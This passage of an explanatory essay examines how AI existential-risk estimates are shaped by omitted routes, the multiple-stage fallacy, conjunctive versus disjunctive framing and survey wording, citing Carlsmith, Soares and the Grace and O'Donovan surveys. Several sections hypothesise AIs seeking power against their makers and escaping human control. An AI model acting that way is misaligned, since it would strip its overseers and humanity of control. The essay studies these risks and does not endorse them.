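Leaving routes off a list causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, similar to the one Barrett and Baum later drew for AI. Some people saw a tree with six named causes and a branch for all other problems, while others saw a tree with three of the named causes missing. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for.

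| Cause | Full tree | Shorter tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown |
| Vandalism | 5% | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

The missing causes account for 39% of failures in the full tree. People with the shorter tree should have put these failures under "all other problems", which would have raised that branch to 47%. Instead, they gave it 14% and spread most of the difference over the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes. Fischhoff and colleagues also found an unpacking effect, in which people judged a branch more important when it was divided into two.

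The car has already failed to start, so the probabilities of the possible causes must add up to 100%, and leaving one out can only change how people divide that total. An estimate of AI risk has no fixed total, so a missing route can make the whole estimate too low. A forecaster who works from a detailed tree of single-system takeovers will probably give too little weight to the branch for everything else. This is a reason to doubt small allowances such as the "maybe" one or two percentage points that Carlsmith added for futures outside his conditions. But the researchers in the 2020 scenario survey gave their highest median estimate to "other scenarios", so experts may not always neglect what a list leaves out.

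Before describing a new route to forecasters, it helps to ask which futures their original estimates covered, because they can easily misremember afterwards. An experiment could also give the list of routes to only half of its participants. Kauk gave every language model a prompt listing four possible causes, so the results can't show whether the list raised their estimates.

### Why a longer chain can lower the total

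Kokotajlo thought the product of his six conditions was too low for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy, which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2016. The fallacy is to list stages that must all happen, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a tiny number. One of Yudkowsky's examples was a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which described six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

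One result can't show that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The better objection is that a candidate who has survived five stages must be much stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be better than even. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the total would have been 16%.

Yudkowsky also thought that people avoid probabilities close to 100% even when the evidence supports them. Over ten stages, a little caution at each one greatly lowers the total. If the right figure for every stage is 95%, the total is 60%, but someone who gives each stage 85% gets 20%. Carlsmith's chain is shorter, so the effect would be smaller. If he had set each of his six probabilities five percentage points too low, correcting them would raise his total from 5.1% to 8.4%. Yudkowsky's last objection was that such lists ignore other ways of reaching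 the same outcome, and a chain that covers only a single AI system does leave them out.

Carlsmith took the problem seriously but pointed out that an argument with too few premises can make it easy to overlook how many separate things have to happen. Someone might give a 50% chance to "dangerous AIs cause an existential catastrophe" without noticing that the AIs would have to seek power on a large scale, people would have to fail to stop them, and the result would have to be permanently bad. If each of these had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be about 22%.

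His three-condition version of the argument is a rough test of whether the number of stages matters. It has half as many stages, but its total also rounds to 5%. He gave 20% to the final condition in the short version, while the three conditions it replaces multiply to 25%. The short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems, which might explain some of that difference. The test is also weak because he chose both sets of figures and may have wanted them to agree. Garfinkel, by contrast, thought his own chain had produced a figure several times too low.

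### Soares's case that many failures lead to ruin

Soares thinks that catastrophe is the default and survival requires many conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts him with Carlsmith, in whose model catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold. Soares thinks any of several failures could cause one. In 2022 he put the chance that misaligned AI would ruin humanity's future within our lifetimes at more than 90%. For humanity to survive, he argued, there must be a workable plan for using early advanced AI to prevent disaster, and a leading developer must adopt the plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers must also solve alignment well enough for the plan to work, and the developer's organisation must function well enough to use the AI responsibly.

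Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he expected readers to accuse him of committing it in reverse. He agreed that nobody should simply multiply the chances of solving each problem, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 15% chance of being competent enough to solve every problem, and otherwise has an independent 20% chance of solving each one. The chance of solving any particular problem is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 32%. The table compares the true chance of survival with the result of multiplying 32% by itself.

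| Number of problems | True chance of survival | Multiplying as if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 0.001% |

Listing more problems can't push the true figure below 15%. Soares made the same point about his own estimate, which can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His high figure therefore depends much more on his low opinion of that competence than on the length of his list. His evidence included the American response to Covid, in which the federal government obstructed private testing. He also allowed some chance that humanity would avoid the alignment problem altogether, for example by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds advanced AI.

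One critic accepted that ruin would look very likely if any one of several plausible failures were enough to cause it, but wanted an argument that each was enough. In the version the critic considered, humanity is doomed if it has less than 20 years to prepare, if alignment isn't fairly easy, or if the research culture isn't competent. If having less than 20 years were enough by itself, humanity would be likely to die out even if alignment were fairly easy and competent researchers were working on it. The critic was not 90% confident of that. A defender of the argument answered that humanity might have only two years, and that nobody was close to solving any of the main problems.

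A much shorter deadline makes the first failure more dangerous. But failing at one problem isn't necessarily fatal just because several remain unsolved. Some solutions might also make up for failures on other problems, as Soares acknowledged.

Other commenters thought Soares's argument had hidden conditions of its own, such as that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. One suggested it also assumed away a world in which several powerful AIs prevent one another from taking over while humans keep some influence. A defender replied that ruin doesn't require a single dominant AI, and that humans would be unlikely to keep their influence in a world full of superhuman AIs. Calling the argument disjunctive doesn't provide the estimate both sides needed of how dangerous rival AIs would be.

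### The same claim in either form

Any such claim can take either form. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Suppose the disaster is permanent human disempowerment, and the conditions are

- A: powerful AIs seek power against their makers' wishes;
- B: people fail to stop AIs that do this;
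- C: obedient AIs gradually displace people anyway.

The disjunctive form, "(A and B) or C", and the conjunctive form, "(A or C) and (B or C)", are true in exactly the same futures. If C holds, both forms are true, and if it doesn't, both require A and B.

With invented probabilities of 40% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C, all independent, the disjunctive form gives

1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28

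or 28%. In the conjunctive form, the first half has a probability of 46%. In those futures the second half has a probability of about 61%, and 0.46 × 0.61 is again 28%. A careless forecaster might instead use 55%, the chance of the second half over all futures, and get 25%. That would be a mistake because C appears in both halves, which makes them more likely to hold together.

Changing the form of a claim can therefore change a forecaster's answer even though the risk stays the same. Writing the claim both ways is a useful check, because if the two totals differ, at least one is wrong.

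### How wording changed researchers' answers

The best evidence on wording comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the exact wordings.

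| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median answer to the question about control was twice the median answer to the first question, although the control question covers fewer futures. Extinction from failing to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, and the first question also includes other kinds, such as extinction from people using AI as a weapon. Anyone who gives 10% to the narrower event should give at least 10% to the broader one.

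Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, which means the two groups should have held similar views. Their smaller 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the broad question and 10% for the one about control.

However, the doubled median exaggerates the difference. In 2023, the share of people who answered at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for the control question, but because many people answer in round numbers, that was just enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. If the wording had no effect, a gap of at least four points would occur by chance in about one such comparison in ten.

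The unpacking effect could explain the higher figure, because "inability to control" suggests a specific way for things to go wrong. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake in a study that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. At a 1982 conference, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of that break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average was over three times as high, although its question required both events.

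AI Impacts draws a different lesson from the AI survey, arguing that people who give at least 5% to a narrow question must also believe that the broad risk is at least 5%. This is sound reasoning about probability, but applied to the control question it would put the broad risk at 10% or more, and people who answered the broad question directly gave a median of 5%. Either those people forgot some ways of losing control, as people forgot the car's ignition, or mentioning control made the other respondents' estimates too high, and the survey results can't show which.

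Asking people to split 100% between outcomes seems to lower high estimates. Almost all respondents also had to assume that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then split 100% between five kinds of long-run outcome, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 16% for the broad question about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% for both, so most of the difference comes from people with high estimates. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have made them more careful, much like listing ways to survive, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

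Wording can change estimates far more than this. AI Impacts mentions a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then gave estimates as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines the 5% median, because a person who means 0.0001% would normally enter 0% or 1%. It also says that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human AI give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who haven't, whereas simple confusion about small numbers should fade with thought. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that 5% is accurate.

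Comparisons between years need the same care, including Globaia's report that the median doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If the 10% came from the control question, it would show no increase. Even if both figures came from the broad question, 47% of researchers had already given at least 10% in 2023, so the median would double if about three or four more in every hundred gave such an answer.

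### When only 3% name existential risk

AI researchers' answers to an open-ended question give a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a survey from the summer of 2024, led from University College London, that asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%.

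O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future and for leaving them no way to frame the risks differently. Their own question avoids both problems, but it measures which risks worry respondents most, not how likely they think those risks are. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In Grace's survey, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, so respondents to the two surveys may hold much the same views.

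The risks that experts worry about most may not be the ones they rate most severe, even when they all judge the same list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts and 24 risks, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among experts' top concerns but twentieth in severity.

The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. The full table in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists existential risk at 3.4%, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the disempowerment category describes humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable and independent, which is close to the multipolar route.

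Adding the four categories gives 10.4%, but an answer could belong to up to three categories, so that sum may include some people more than once. The share of answers in at least one of the four is between 4.0% and 10.4%. Some of these answers may also concern ordinary failures of control that would never threaten humanity's future. An open question also doesn't remind people of dangers they might have overlooked, so it may underestimate how many would worry about losing control to AI if someone described that danger to them.
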